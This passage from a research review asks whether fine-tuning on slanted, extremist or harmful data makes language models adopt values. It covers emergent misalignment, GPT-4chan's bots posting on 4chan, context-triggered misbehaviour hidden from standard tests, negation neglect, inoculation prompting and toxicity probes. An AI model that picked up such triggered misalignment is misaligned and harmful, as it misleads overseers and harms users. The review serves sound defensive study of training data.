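| Right-leaning economics | 200 | 28% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Right-leaning economics, chatbot's tone | 200 | 2% | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Right-leaning business advice | 62 | 8% | 0.39 | 0.20 |
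| Left-leaning economics | 200 | 1% | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Right-leaning music | 100 | 51% | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Left-leaning music | 100 | 6% | 0.28 | 0.40 |

Balanced economics and right-leaning economics raised the score on the hard-right prompts by the same amount, so much of that increase may come from any fine-tuning making the model easier to steer. The neutral questions are much better evidence of a changed default, because the result was 0% for one dataset and 28% for the other.

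The 28% and 51% are imprecise because they average over only eight questions with very different results. The model trained on right-leaning economics gave extreme answers to 70% of the questions about Jewish people and none of those about gay marriage or women in leadership. The 95% confidence intervals are 7% to 48% for economics and 23% to 80% for music. The figures also depend on what the judge model counted as extreme, although the researchers read every answer it had flagged and largely agreed.

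The low figures for left-leaning data do not show that it is safe, because questions about ethnic groups readily draw out hard-right views, while hard-left extremism may appear in answers to other questions. When asked to make the best case for violent revolution, the model trained on left-leaning economics wrote that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it. That prompt invited an extreme answer, but the model also scored well above the balanced-economics model on the hard-left prompts.

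Rewriting the right-leaning economics answers in a chatbot's usual style, with the same content, cut extreme answers to neutral questions from 28% to 2%. This is consistent with the model inferring who is speaking, since a reply that sounds like the ordinary Assistant is weaker evidence that a different character has replaced it. But snobbish answers about classical music produced extreme answers slightly more often in the chatbot's tone (12%) than in the original tone (7%).

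The shift extended to ten topics outside economics, including criminal justice and the environment. Right-leaning economics moved the model's answers on these topics to the right, and left-leaning economics moved them to the left by a similar amount. The business advice moved them about three-quarters as far. Workplace answers that stressed diversity and systemic causes moved them 90% as far as left-leaning economics. The business and workplace datasets are the most worrying for ordinary developers, who might assemble something similar without any political purpose.

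Some of the spread is probably shallow. Models trained on right-leaning answers also became more likely to turn right at a fork in the road and to stir clockwise, presumably because of associations with the word "right". The models also didn't always take on a consistent ideology. The one trained on right-leaning economics would discuss race and IQ in academic language but resisted conspiracy theories, and the one trained to be snobbish about classical music moved left on the environment.

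Prompting moved the answers in the same direction as fine-tuning, but not as far. With five training examples in its prompt, the original model shifted almost as much as the fine-tuned models on new economics questions. It shifted less on other topics, and examples of right-leaning economics had little effect on most of those topics. The most extreme answers appeared only after fine-tuning. A developer who tested a few examples in a prompt before fine-tuning would have seen the direction of the change but not its full size.

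The shifts also appeared in other settings, though some were much smaller. In Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, the average shift was 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left, compared with 0.19 and 0.17 in GPT-4.1. On a standard set of opinion-survey questions, the partisan score moved from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training. Scores on school mathematics stayed within one percentage point, so the political models had not simply broken down.

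These models met some of the criteria for value adoption, because their default answers changed across topics. Graham and colleagues did not argue with the models, give them other roles or offer them real choices, so it remains unclear how firmly the models held their new views.

### Fine-tuning on extremist text itself

None of the datasets described so far contains extremist writing. The most famous model trained on such material is GPT-4chan, which the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher released in June 2022. *Automated Trolling*, a university paper, says he fine-tuned an open model on more than 134 million posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board. Engadget's *AI trained on 4chan's most hateful board is just as toxic* reports that he then used the model to run bots that wrote 15,000 posts on the same board in 24 hours. Hundreds of researchers and developers signed a statement condemning this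 deployment (The Gradient, 2022).

The model wrote convincing racist posts in 4chan threads, as it was trained to do. Nobody compared the views it expressed on unrelated subjects with those of the original model. Kilcher reported that it gave more truthful answers than similar models on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but he acknowledged to Fortune (2022) that readers might object that the test itself was at fault.

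*The Industrialization of Terrorist Propaganda* (Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie, 2019) describes an earlier experiment, which fine-tuned four copies of GPT-2 on extremists' own words. One was trained on the manifestos of white supremacist killers, one on speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, and the other two on anarchist and Marxist-Leninist texts. The researchers had each model continue the phrase "The greatest danger facing the world today is" and analysed the vocabulary and topics of the results. The four models wrote in clearly different ways that matched their sources.

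One output from the white supremacist model called for the destruction of Christianity. The researchers traced it to a manifesto that presents arguments against Christianity to rebut them. The model had learned to continue even the parts that the manifesto's author rejected, which looks more like imitation than belief. Prompting soon made such fine-tuning unnecessary for producing propaganda. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that GPT-3 could continue extremist text in the same style after seeing a few posts or paragraphs.

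More recent work has other aims. *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) found that models fine-tuned on posts from online communities matched the communities' tone and toxicity better than prompted models did, but it measured imitation rather than a change in values. *XGUARD* (2025), a safety benchmark, used fine-tuning data that paired the most dangerous extremist content with a standard safety disclaimer as the model's reply. This data teaches the model how to respond to extremism and never shows the Assistant speaking as an extremist.

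No published experiment appears to have fine-tuned a modern assistant on extremist text, compared it with suitable controls and tested its values on unrelated topics. The most similar experiments suggest that the result would depend on the form of the data. Manifestos presented as documents might mostly teach a model to write manifestos, while the same arguments presented as the Assistant's replies would probably change its default behavior.

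### Mixing in ordinary data

Critics argue that training only on slanted or harmful replies exaggerates the danger, since real fine-tuning datasets are rarely so uniform. Ordinary data does weaken the effect. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but only when insecure code made up 75% of the examples in the coding dataset. They also found that datasets written by people rather than by a model caused broad misalignment only when the original model was already slightly misaligned or the training had made it slightly incoherent.

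Graham and colleagues mixed their economics answers with an equal number of ordinary assistant replies. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift, which remained significant on all ten topics, while the right-leaning model shifted significantly on only two.

Fine-tuning can cause a shift that appears only in certain contexts and is easy to miss in an average. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the prompt also asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%. The rate with that prompt was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code.

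They found the same pattern with recipes. In one dataset, 20% of the recipes were fish recipes containing poison, and the rest were safe. GPT-4o trained on it answered ordinary questions normally, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. Further training on good examples did not fully remove this kind of effect. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, the insecure-code model still gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of the questions in the Python format, compared with zero for the original model.

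By analogy, a model trained on data that included a small share of extremist forum replies might show no extremist views on a political questionnaire but express them when a prompt looked like a forum thread. A test of whether the model had adopted extremist values would need to include such prompts, although a shift that appeared only in response to them would not count as adoption.

Harmful data also does not always change a model. *Alignment Forecasting* tested combinations of model, dataset and type of misbehaviour, and found a significant increase in misbehaviour in only about 22% of them. The benchmark included harmless datasets and many kinds of misbehaviour that a given dataset did not target, so 22% is not the chance that harmful data has some effect. A system that read the data beforehand predicted fairly well which combinations would show an increase, scoring 0.80 on a scale where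 chance is 0.5. Leading models that simply gave a forecast scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

### Tracing the shift to training examples

If only some examples cause the shift, a developer could remove them and keep the rest. One way to find them is to compare the direction in which each example pushes the model's weights with the direction that makes harmful answers more likely:

score_i = (g_i · g_harm) / (|g_i| |g_harm|)

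Here *g_i* is the change to the weights that training on example *i* would produce, and *g_harm* is the change that would make the harmful answers more likely. The score is 1 when the two changes point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. An example can therefore score highly even if its text has nothing in common with the harmful answers.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) tested this score and a slightly more accurate one, then checked the results by retraining the model. After fine-tuning on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the 20% with the most influence lowered the rate to 40%, and removing the 20% with the least raised it to almost 55%.

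A safety classifier could not do this nearly as well. It correctly labelled all the advice as harmful, but removing the examples it rated worst barely changed the result. A random 5% of the dataset, about 300 examples, produced as much misalignment as the whole dataset, while 1% had little effect. The most influential examples also differed between models, so a list made for one model would be less useful for another.

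Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, made a similar method fast enough for large datasets. They first tested whether it could tell insecure code from closely matched secure code using only each example's similarity to a model's harmful answers on other subjects. It ranked an insecure example above a secure one 87% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60% of the time for a Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing.

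They then scored all 939,343 examples in a public post-training dataset, which took about an hour on eight processors, and removed the 20% most closely aligned with unsafe answers. Training on the rest reduced the success rate of an automated attack designed to elicit harmful replies by up to 22%. Much of the removed data looked innocent, including arithmetic word problems and records of software tools failing. Neither team traced a political shift. The slanted economics answers would be a natural next test, because each one is defensible by itself and a filter for hateful content would keep them all.

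## Whether labels, quotation and third-person telling prevent adoption

A developer who wants a model to recognise extremist arguments may prefer to keep them in the training data and mark them as false or as someone else's words. A manifesto could have a header that labels its claims false, appear in a novel as a character's speech, or be quoted in a news report. People rely on such cues when they read, and models handle them well in a prompt, but the cues work much less well in training.

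### Documents labelled as false

In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents that made false claims. One set said that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and another described an invented dentist in Portland. Two more covered 24 invented novelists and 50 invented things from different fields. In one condition, strongly worded text before and after each document said that its contents were untrue. Penman then asked the model about the claims and counted the answers that treated them as false.

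| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without labels | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents labelled as false | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Goggles, "fictional" version | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| Goggles, "planted as a test" version | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |

With labels, the model treated the claims as false about 9% of the time on average, no more often than without labels. The last two rows show Penman's remedy, which edits the training gradient. It raised that rate to about 91%.

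The failure is called negation neglect, a name from an earlier paper by Mayne and colleagues. According to Penman, they also tested behaviour, which is closer to a value than a factual claim is. They fine-tuned a model on demonstrations of misbehaviour labelled as forbidden, and it adopted the misbehaviour nearly as often as a model trained on the same demonstrations without the label.

Nobody is sure why this happens. Penman suggests that the label may have too little weight because it is only a few sentences and the document is much longer. A model can also get better at predicting a story about Sheeran's victory without ever using the label. Models can understand such labels. Slocum and colleagues found that models easily spotted similar disclaimers when asked whether a document was trustworthy, but still came to believe the claims when trained on it. In their experiments the disclaimers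 did weaken belief in the most outlandish claims, which makes the Sheeran result a little surprising, though the two studies used different models and documents.

These experiments are more one-sided than ordinary pretraining. The Sheeran set has about 10,000 documents that all promote one claim, whereas a web corpus that contains quotations of a conspiracy theory usually also contains many pages rejecting it. The experiments are therefore a better guide to training on a dataset of propaganda with a warning at the top of each item than to ordinary pretraining.

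### Editing the gradient instead of the text

The gradient determines how each training step changes a model's weights. Penman left the original weights alone and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model. Goggles is a group of small networks, one for each part of the adapter. For every token, each network reads the activity entering its part of the adapter, the gradient arriving there, and what the adapter currently contributes. It then computes a correction *r*, and training proceeds with the edited gradient:

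g_edited = g + r

The networks first have to learn which corrections to make. Penman trained them as follows:

1. Language models wrote about 40,000 documents on some 4,000 false or invented subjects, with questions about each. Penman added four of six existing document sets and kept the other two, on Sheeran and the dentist, for the final tests.
2. The original model, acting as a teacher, answered the questions with the source paragraph and a note about its fictional status in the prompt. For an invented polymer, the teacher gave the reported strength and added that neither the polymer nor its discoverer exists.
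3. A student copy trained an adapter on the documents without the note, while Goggles edited its gradients.
4. Penman compared the student's answers with the teacher's and adjusted Goggles to bring them closer together.

The quantity that Goggles learns to reduce is:

L = Σ ( KL_claims + λ KL_unrelated )

KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the student's next-token probabilities are from the target's. The first term covers questions about the made-up claims, where the target is the teacher. The second covers unrelated questions, where the student should answer as the original model would. Penman set λ, the weight on the second term, to 1. Without that term, Goggles might learn to make the model call everything fictional.

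After this preparation, Penman froze Goggles and used it while training new adapters on new documents, without labels or a teacher. Penman then discarded Goggles, leaving ordinary adapters. The model's scores on two general tests stayed within chance variation, and it kept nearly all its true knowledge about the surrounding subjects.

A model trained this way can still recite the details in its training documents, and it also identifies them as invented. For factual claims, instrumental exposure should have this result. A simpler method trains the student to match a teacher's answers about the documents it is learning. It did about as well on the Sheeran and dentist claims (95% and 100%), but it needs new questions and teacher answers for every subject, which would be impractical for a large corpus.

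Penman hopes Goggles could let developers train on examples of bad behaviour without the model adopting it. So far the evidence covers only factual claims, in adapters on one small model. The method also stops working if the later training uses a lower learning rate than the preparation. Stopping a model from adopting a political value would be harder, because labelling an argument for expelling a minority as fictional does not rebut it.

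### The same sentences as a reply, a report and a worksheet

Much of the extremist text in a corpus is attributed to someone. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, ran the most careful test of whether attribution keeps a model from adopting the beliefs in such text, using material from psychiatry. In Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy, a core belief about oneself shapes a person's passing thoughts, coping, memory and explanations of events. The researchers asked whether a language model that learned only the passing thoughts would also acquire the belief and its other effects.

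The researchers chose the beliefs that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the three opposite beliefs. For each of the six, GPT-4o wrote 343 short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Automatic screening rejected reactions that named the belief. The researchers then trained a separate adapter on each set.

To measure the result, clinicians wrote 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one per belief. The model's choice was the reply with the highest length-normalised log-probability, the same kind of score used in the vocabulary-matched stance test. Nine clinical raters who had not seen the answer key matched 79.5% of the replies to the intended belief, compared with 16.7% expected from guessing. The main analysis used only the five kinds of question that training had not covered, such as what the person would do next or why the event happened.

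In all ten models, ranging from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, the share of choices that matched the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points, from an average of 16.7%. Training on neutral replies to the same events did not produce this rise, and shared wording explained little of it. Among choices with the right tone, negative or positive, 46–52% matched the trained belief, compared with the 33% expected if the models had picked up only the tone. The exception was training on "unlovable", which moved models further towards "worthless". The clinicians also confused these two beliefs most often.

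Wu and colleagues then presented the same sentences in four ways: as the model's own replies in a conversation, as the thoughts of a man called Sam, as entries in the model's own thought record (a diary used in therapy), and as examples on a therapy worksheet. The table shows the shift towards the trained belief in percentage points.

| Presentation | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
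| Own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Sam's thoughts | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Worksheet examples | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Attribution reduced the shift, but more than half of it remained even with the worksheet. The models had learned to predict the sentences about equally well in all four formats, and Qwen learned the worksheet best, so weaker learning of the text doesn't explain the smaller shifts. The thought record is in the first person, yet it shifted the models less than the report about Sam. Wu and colleagues therefore attribute the difference to whether the sentences appear as the model's own side of a conversation, not to the word "I". This is the most likely explanation but not the only one, because the four formats also differ in other ways.

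Attributing the belief to Sam did little to confine it to him. Models trained on Sam's thoughts changed their judgements about him somewhat more than their judgements about themselves, and models trained on their own replies showed the reverse, but this interaction was only two to four points. Judgements about Jordan, who never appeared in training, changed by about as much.

The models trained on their own replies also behaved differently. On factual questions that both groups could answer correctly, those trained on reactions of incapable people chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as those trained on the opposite belief. When the researchers removed the training prompt or replaced it with a standard assistant prompt, 44–88% of the shift in the questionnaire remained. By the tests described earlier, these are good signs of adoption, though Wu and colleagues did not run these tests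 on the models trained on the reports or worksheets.

One result weakens the case for calling what the models learned a "belief". When the researchers subtracted each reply's score after a neutral opening ("Say something."), Llama's shift fell from about 22 points to 6.1 and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. Much of the effect was a general readiness to produce such replies in any situation. The researchers also did not challenge the models with contrary evidence. Self-doubt differs greatly from hostility to an out-group, which safety training opposes much more directly.

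### Stories about human characters

Fiction puts more distance between the model and the words, because a narrator describes people who are plainly not the Assistant. *Story Imprinting* found that this distance offers limited protection. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the person asking becomes insulting and the helper, still friendly in tone, starts giving subtly harmful advice. In the rest, everyone stays polite and the advice is good.

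An automated user chatted with the model about ordinary subjects absent from the stories, such as a kitchen circuit breaker that keeps tripping. The model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations when the user turned rude and in none when the user stayed polite. With rude users, the rate was 0.3% for the original model and 0.9% for a model trained only on the benign stories. The other stories, 1.7% of the dataset, were therefore enough to cause this behavior, and an ordinary safety test with polite users would not have revealed it.

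A model can adopt a character's trait even when the character never expresses it in words. In another experiment, Kimi-K2.6 was trained on stories in which a helper gives good advice about spreadsheets while the narration hints at pleasure or reluctance, for example by having the helper's fingers pause mid-keystroke when the subject comes up. The model then had to choose between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone. It picked the spreadsheet 66% of the time after the stories of enjoyment and 16% after the stories of reluctance, compared with 43% after neutral stories. The stories of enjoyment also made it choose logic puzzles over requests for comforting books and films more often, a choice that none of the stories mentioned.

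A model copies some characters more than others. The researchers mixed stories about helpful people, who start talking about bees when someone tells them not to do something, with stories about dismissive people, who talk about crows instead. They also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. The Assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When a system prompt made the model dismissive, the pattern reversed. The model had learned both habits, and the role it was playing determined which one appeared.

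The researchers call this the affinity effect, and it extends to moral opinions. They wrote stories in which one character argues for putting future generations first and another for helping people alive today, and gave one side props from elite universities, such as a Yale sweatshirt. The model gave future-focused answers to open questions 54.8% of the time when the elite characters favoured the future, 27.5% when the props were assigned at random, and 21.1% when the elite characters favoured the present. The result was less clear for a choice between two charities, because even random assignment raised the model's preference for the future-focused one from 16.3% to 69.2%.

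*Story Imprinting* notes that its results may conflict with the persona selection model, since none of the characters is an AI. A looser version of that account could explain the results if the model represents the Assistant partly as a helpful, educated person, because evidence about how such people behave would then also be evidence about the Assistant. In most of these experiments, however, the model wrote the stories in its own turn in response to user requests, so they were not entirely separate from the Assistant's role. The researchers also trained a base model on the stories as plain documents and largely reproduced the affinity effect, which suggests that the chat format isn't essential.

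### Assertion, hedging and the word "I"

Brazilek and Dunn's study of animal-welfare writing seems at first to contradict the work on first-person reactions. They fine-tuned base models on sets of 100 passages of about 140 characters each. The table shows how much each stylistic feature moved the vocabulary-matched score towards pro-animal answers, compared with training on matched passages without that feature.

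| Feature of the training text | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty instead of tentative claims | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| First person instead of third | +0.003 (not significant) | not significant |

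Brazilek and Dunn conclude that models adopt a position when text asserts it, but learn only about the scene when text describes one. Their evidence is stronger for hedging than for certainty, which had almost no effect in the larger model. Their example of certainty is also a factual claim, that sensors have "conclusively confirmed" the presence of a trapped animal, so it may not assert a moral position at all.

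The original Llama model already scored +0.774, and most of the fine-tuned versions scored lower. The score fell to +0.688 after training on confident text and to +0.496 after training on tentative text. In these cases, assertion weakened an existing stance less than tentative wording did, rather than instilling a new one. The score rose above the original only after training on moral vocabulary, evaluative wording, severe depictions of harm, or the unhedged half of the hedging pairs.

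Grammatical person made no difference in Brazilek and Dunn's experiment, whereas Wu and colleagues found that a model's own replies shifted it more than reports about Sam. These results are compatible because Brazilek and Dunn changed the pronoun, while Wu and colleagues changed who was speaking in the conversation. Brazilek and Dunn replaced "the crew member opened the vent panel" with "I opened the vent panel" in a free-standing document. The base model had no Assistant role to attach that "I" to, so either way the sentence was about some unknown writer. Wu and colleagues' thought record also shows that "I" has only a weak effect when the model isn't the speaker. In the experiment on insecure code, relabelling the speaker from "assistant" to another user nearly removed the misalignment, which also suggests that the speaker's role matters.

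A hundred short passages may also be too few to reveal a small effect of grammatical person, and the sentence about the vent panel expresses no opinion that the model could attribute to the speaker. Still, a developer who rewrote a manifesto from "we must" to "they say they must" should not expect the change in pronouns to make much difference. It seems to matter more who speaks in the training format, how much that speaker resembles the Assistant, and whether the text endorses the view.

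### Asking for the bad trait during training

An instruction to pretend can keep a model from adopting a false claim even when a label saying "this is false" does not. When Slocum and colleagues told a model to act as though the false information were true, training on the documents no longer implanted the belief effectively. The instruction provided a reason for going along with the claim other than its being true.

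Inoculation prompting applies this idea to behaviour. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated it in *Inoculation Prompting* by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When they added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it afterwards, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. The prompt already explained the Spanish, so the model did not learn to use it by default.

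Tan and colleagues then tried the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including insecure code. Misalignment fell to very low levels, while the models still learned the narrow task. The prompt worked even on the one dataset that contained nothing harmful, only strange tastes in art and music. A similarly worded prompt that did not describe the fault had no such effect. They also think this explains why giving a legitimate reason for requesting insecure code prevents most of the misalignment.

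The proposed mechanism is that the prompt makes the bad reply less surprising. Take a simplified model that chooses between an abusive reply and a polite one, and gives the abusive one probability *p*. Training on an abusive example pushes its preference towards abuse with a strength of:

push = 1 − p

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is normally 0.01, so the push is 0.99. If an instruction to be abusive raises *p* to 0.95, the push falls to 0.05, about a twentieth as strong. This fits the persona selection model, since an abusive reply written on request is poor evidence of the speaker's character.

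Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, ran the test that comes closest to hateful text. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 24,000 persuasive and toxic replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. Four of five inoculation prompts lowered the model's later harassment score, compared with ordinary training plus a safety instruction at test time. The fifth, which asked for a reply that would trigger a moderation system, did not. Asking for "a very mean and disrespectful response" worked better than asking for a harassing one. The model's replies were no less persuasive, and perhaps slightly more so.

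Wichers and colleagues found that the prompts that best drew out a bad behaviour before training also tended to be the best at preventing it, with a correlation of 0.69 for the Reddit data. However, the inoculated Reddit models followed instructions less well when the training data were clean, and preliminary results suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. The developer must also know in advance which trait to name, which would have been difficult for the innocuous-looking answers about economics.

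### Where the trait goes

An inoculated model has usually learned the trait and tied it to a context. Tan and colleagues still brought out broad misalignment with system prompts that had never appeared in training, including one about writing code. Dubiński and colleagues found the same after training on insecure code, the Hitler biography and a dataset of obvious lies. Inoculated models behaved well on standard questions but badly when the prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if its meaning was the opposite. Training on the model's own outputs, or on examples that included reasoning, reduced this problem but did not remove it.

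*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the internal state that each prompt produced in Qwen2.5 models with the models' state during inoculated training. The closer the two states were, the more the suppressed behaviour returned, and this closeness predicted the return better than any similarity in wording did. The result is a correlation from two behaviours in one family of models. If it holds more widely, developers could use it to search for dangerous prompts that look harmless.

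The Reddit experiment is a partial exception. When Wichers and colleagues asked the inoculated model to write something mean, it scored lower for harassment than the model trained without inoculation. But inoculation made two of the six models they tested more likely to misbehave on request.

Several 2026 variants are meant to keep the benefit of inoculation without the hidden trigger. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) uses the inoculation prompt only on examples that show the bad trait. Clean examples get neutral prompts, unrelated statements or negated versions of the inoculation prompt, so that good behaviour also appears next to similar wording. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) found that inoculation suppressed other traits in the same data more strongly when the model was trained to predict the prompts as well as the replies, which is a drawback if a developer wants to keep those traits.

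Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, address a problem that matters more for extremist text. A safety-trained model refuses to write hate speech even when the inoculation prompt instructs it to, so the prompt does not make hateful replies more likely. Inoculation prompting failed for this reason in their hate speech test. They instead train one adapter on the bad trait alone, attach it with its weights frozen while a second adapter learns from the mixed data, and then discard the first. Because the first adapter already accounts for the hateful part of the data, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it.

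This suppressed the hate speech. In three other experiments, the basic version left none of the hidden triggers that inoculation prompting created, but it also kept less of the trait the researchers wanted. Across all nine experiments, the results were too uncertain to show how much better the method is. To use it against extremism, a developer would first have to build a small extremist adapter and make sure nobody released it.

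A fourth variant puts the explanation in midtraining. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, invented a special token and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents saying that AIs may misbehave in the context marked by that token and nowhere else. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the token in the prompt. Without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained without the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%.

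Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on the risky advice and about as well on the broader tests. The misbehaviour also wasn't confined to prompts containing the token, since telling the model that it was in "quarantine mode" without using the token brought risky advice back to 51%. Adding more documents eventually raised the rate, which reached 38% at 1.8 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues suspect negation neglect. Every document shows an AI misbehaving and says that this happens only in a special context, so with enough repetition the model may learn more from the misbehaviour than from the restriction.

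### Extremist text in scholarship, news and recruitment material

None of these experiments used extremist writing, so what follows is inference. Where a passage appears in the training format is probably the first thing to get right. In a dataset for teaching a model to moderate content, for example, if the user's message contains the propaganda and the training error excludes it, the model learns only to write the analysis that follows. If the Assistant's reply recites the propaganda at length before criticising it, the model is also trained to produce propaganda in its own voice, and the criticism may be no more effective than a disclaimer.

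News reports attribute extremist claims to named people. The report on Sam did this too, and most of the shift remained. But a good news report also quotes the movement's opponents and victims. Wu and colleagues found that replacing some of the sentences expressing a belief with sentences expressing another belief reduced adoption of the first more than replacing them with neutral sentences did. A news archive that quotes several sides should therefore be safer than a collection of extracts from one movement, even if every extract is carefully attributed.

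Scholarship often describes extremist ideas in a detached and hedged style. The animal-welfare results suggest that this style would pass on little of the extremists' stance. It might also do little to preserve a model's existing opposition to that stance, because hedged and purely descriptive passages about animals left the small Llama model less favourable to animals than before. A history that says plainly why a racist argument is false may be better training text than one that only summarises it. This is consistent with the finding that rewriting harmful pages as explanations during pretraining helps, although that work measured compliance with harmful requests, not political views.

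If the affinity effect carries over to recruitment material, I worry more about a patient, educated adviser answering a lonely newcomer's questions than about a man shouting slurs, because the adviser resembles the Assistant far more.

A toxicity filter would catch the second but probably not the first. Turning such material into fiction would not solve the problem, since the harmful helpers in *Story Imprinting* were fictional and friendly too.

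Inoculation would suit a developer who has to train a model on extremist replies, for example to build a simulator for training moderators. The instruction would need to name the ideology. If a safety-trained model refuses it, an adapter is the better option. With either method, later tests should include forum-style prompts (as for diluted data), requests to role-play a recruiter, and instructions not to be extremist.

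## What measurements inside the model show

A model that recognises a test can give answers that hide a preference, and perhaps make choices that hide it too. Researchers can also look for the preference in the model's internal activity. This only helps if knowing about extremism and favouring it produce different activity. The evidence on this comes from studies of toxicity, party politics and fictional villains, not from extremist text.

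### Directions, probes and steering

A language model represents each token of text as a list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list at every layer. In Llama 3.1 8B the list has 4,096 numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is a way the point can move, for example as the text becomes more toxic.

To find such a direction, researchers run the model on labelled examples, record the activations *h* and train a probe:

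P(toxic | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here *w* is the direction, *b* is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability. The product w · h measures how far the activations lie along the direction. A simpler method takes the average activations for texts that show a trait and subtracts the average for texts that show its opposite.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. In the 4chan experiment, slightly better probes meant that the exposed model represented toxicity more clearly, not that it approved of it. To test whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers add a multiple of it while the model writes, which they call steering:

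h′ = h + αw

In an invented two-dimensional example, the direction is *w* = (0.6, 0.8) and the activations are *h* = (2, 1), so the score *w* · *h* is 2. Adding α*w* with α = 3 changes the activations to (3.8, 3.4) and the score to 5. The score must rise by exactly 3 because *w* has length 1, so evidence about the model has to come from the text it then writes. If a positive α makes the text more toxic, a negative α makes it less toxic, and a random direction does neither, *w* probably has a causal role. Even then, steering may push the model into a state it would never reach by itself.

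Some studies also use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and usually choose a feature's name by reading the texts that activate it most.

### Toxicity after preference training

The 4chan experiment was motivated by evidence that preference training bypasses toxic mechanisms without removing them. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) presented that evidence in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, a study of GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters. They trained a probe that detected toxicity with 94% accuracy, then looked for neurons that push the model's activations in the probe's direction. Most of the closest matches promoted swear words and insults. On prompts chosen to draw out toxic text, subtracting the probe's direction while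 the model wrote lowered the average toxicity of its output from 0.453 to 0.245.

Lee and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of preference training, on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the weights had barely changed and the toxic neurons were still there. Small changes spread over many layers kept the activations away from the region that triggers those neurons. When they multiplied the input weights of just seven of the neurons by ten, toxicity went back up to 0.458.

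Lee later co-wrote a correction, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024). The researchers set selected neurons in the original model to the activity they had after DPO and left the others unchanged. If DPO worked by quieting the toxic neurons, changing only those should reproduce most of its effect. The table gives toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Original | After DPO | Only the 256 most toxic neurons changed | Four larger groups changed |
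|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for between 2.5% and 24% of the effect. DPO had slightly shifted the activity of all the neurons in the layers studied. About half of the neurons moved the activations away from toxicity and the rest moved them towards it, with a net reduction in toxicity. The four groups in the last column include neurons that push against toxicity and became more active.

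A developer could not remove toxicity by deleting a few neurons. The broader finding still holds, because the weights barely changed in the newer models either. The seven-neuron experiment shows one way to bring toxicity back, but DPO may not have suppressed it by reversing the same process. Neither study provides much evidence about beliefs, because the probes mostly detected swear words.

### Party politics in Llama 3.1

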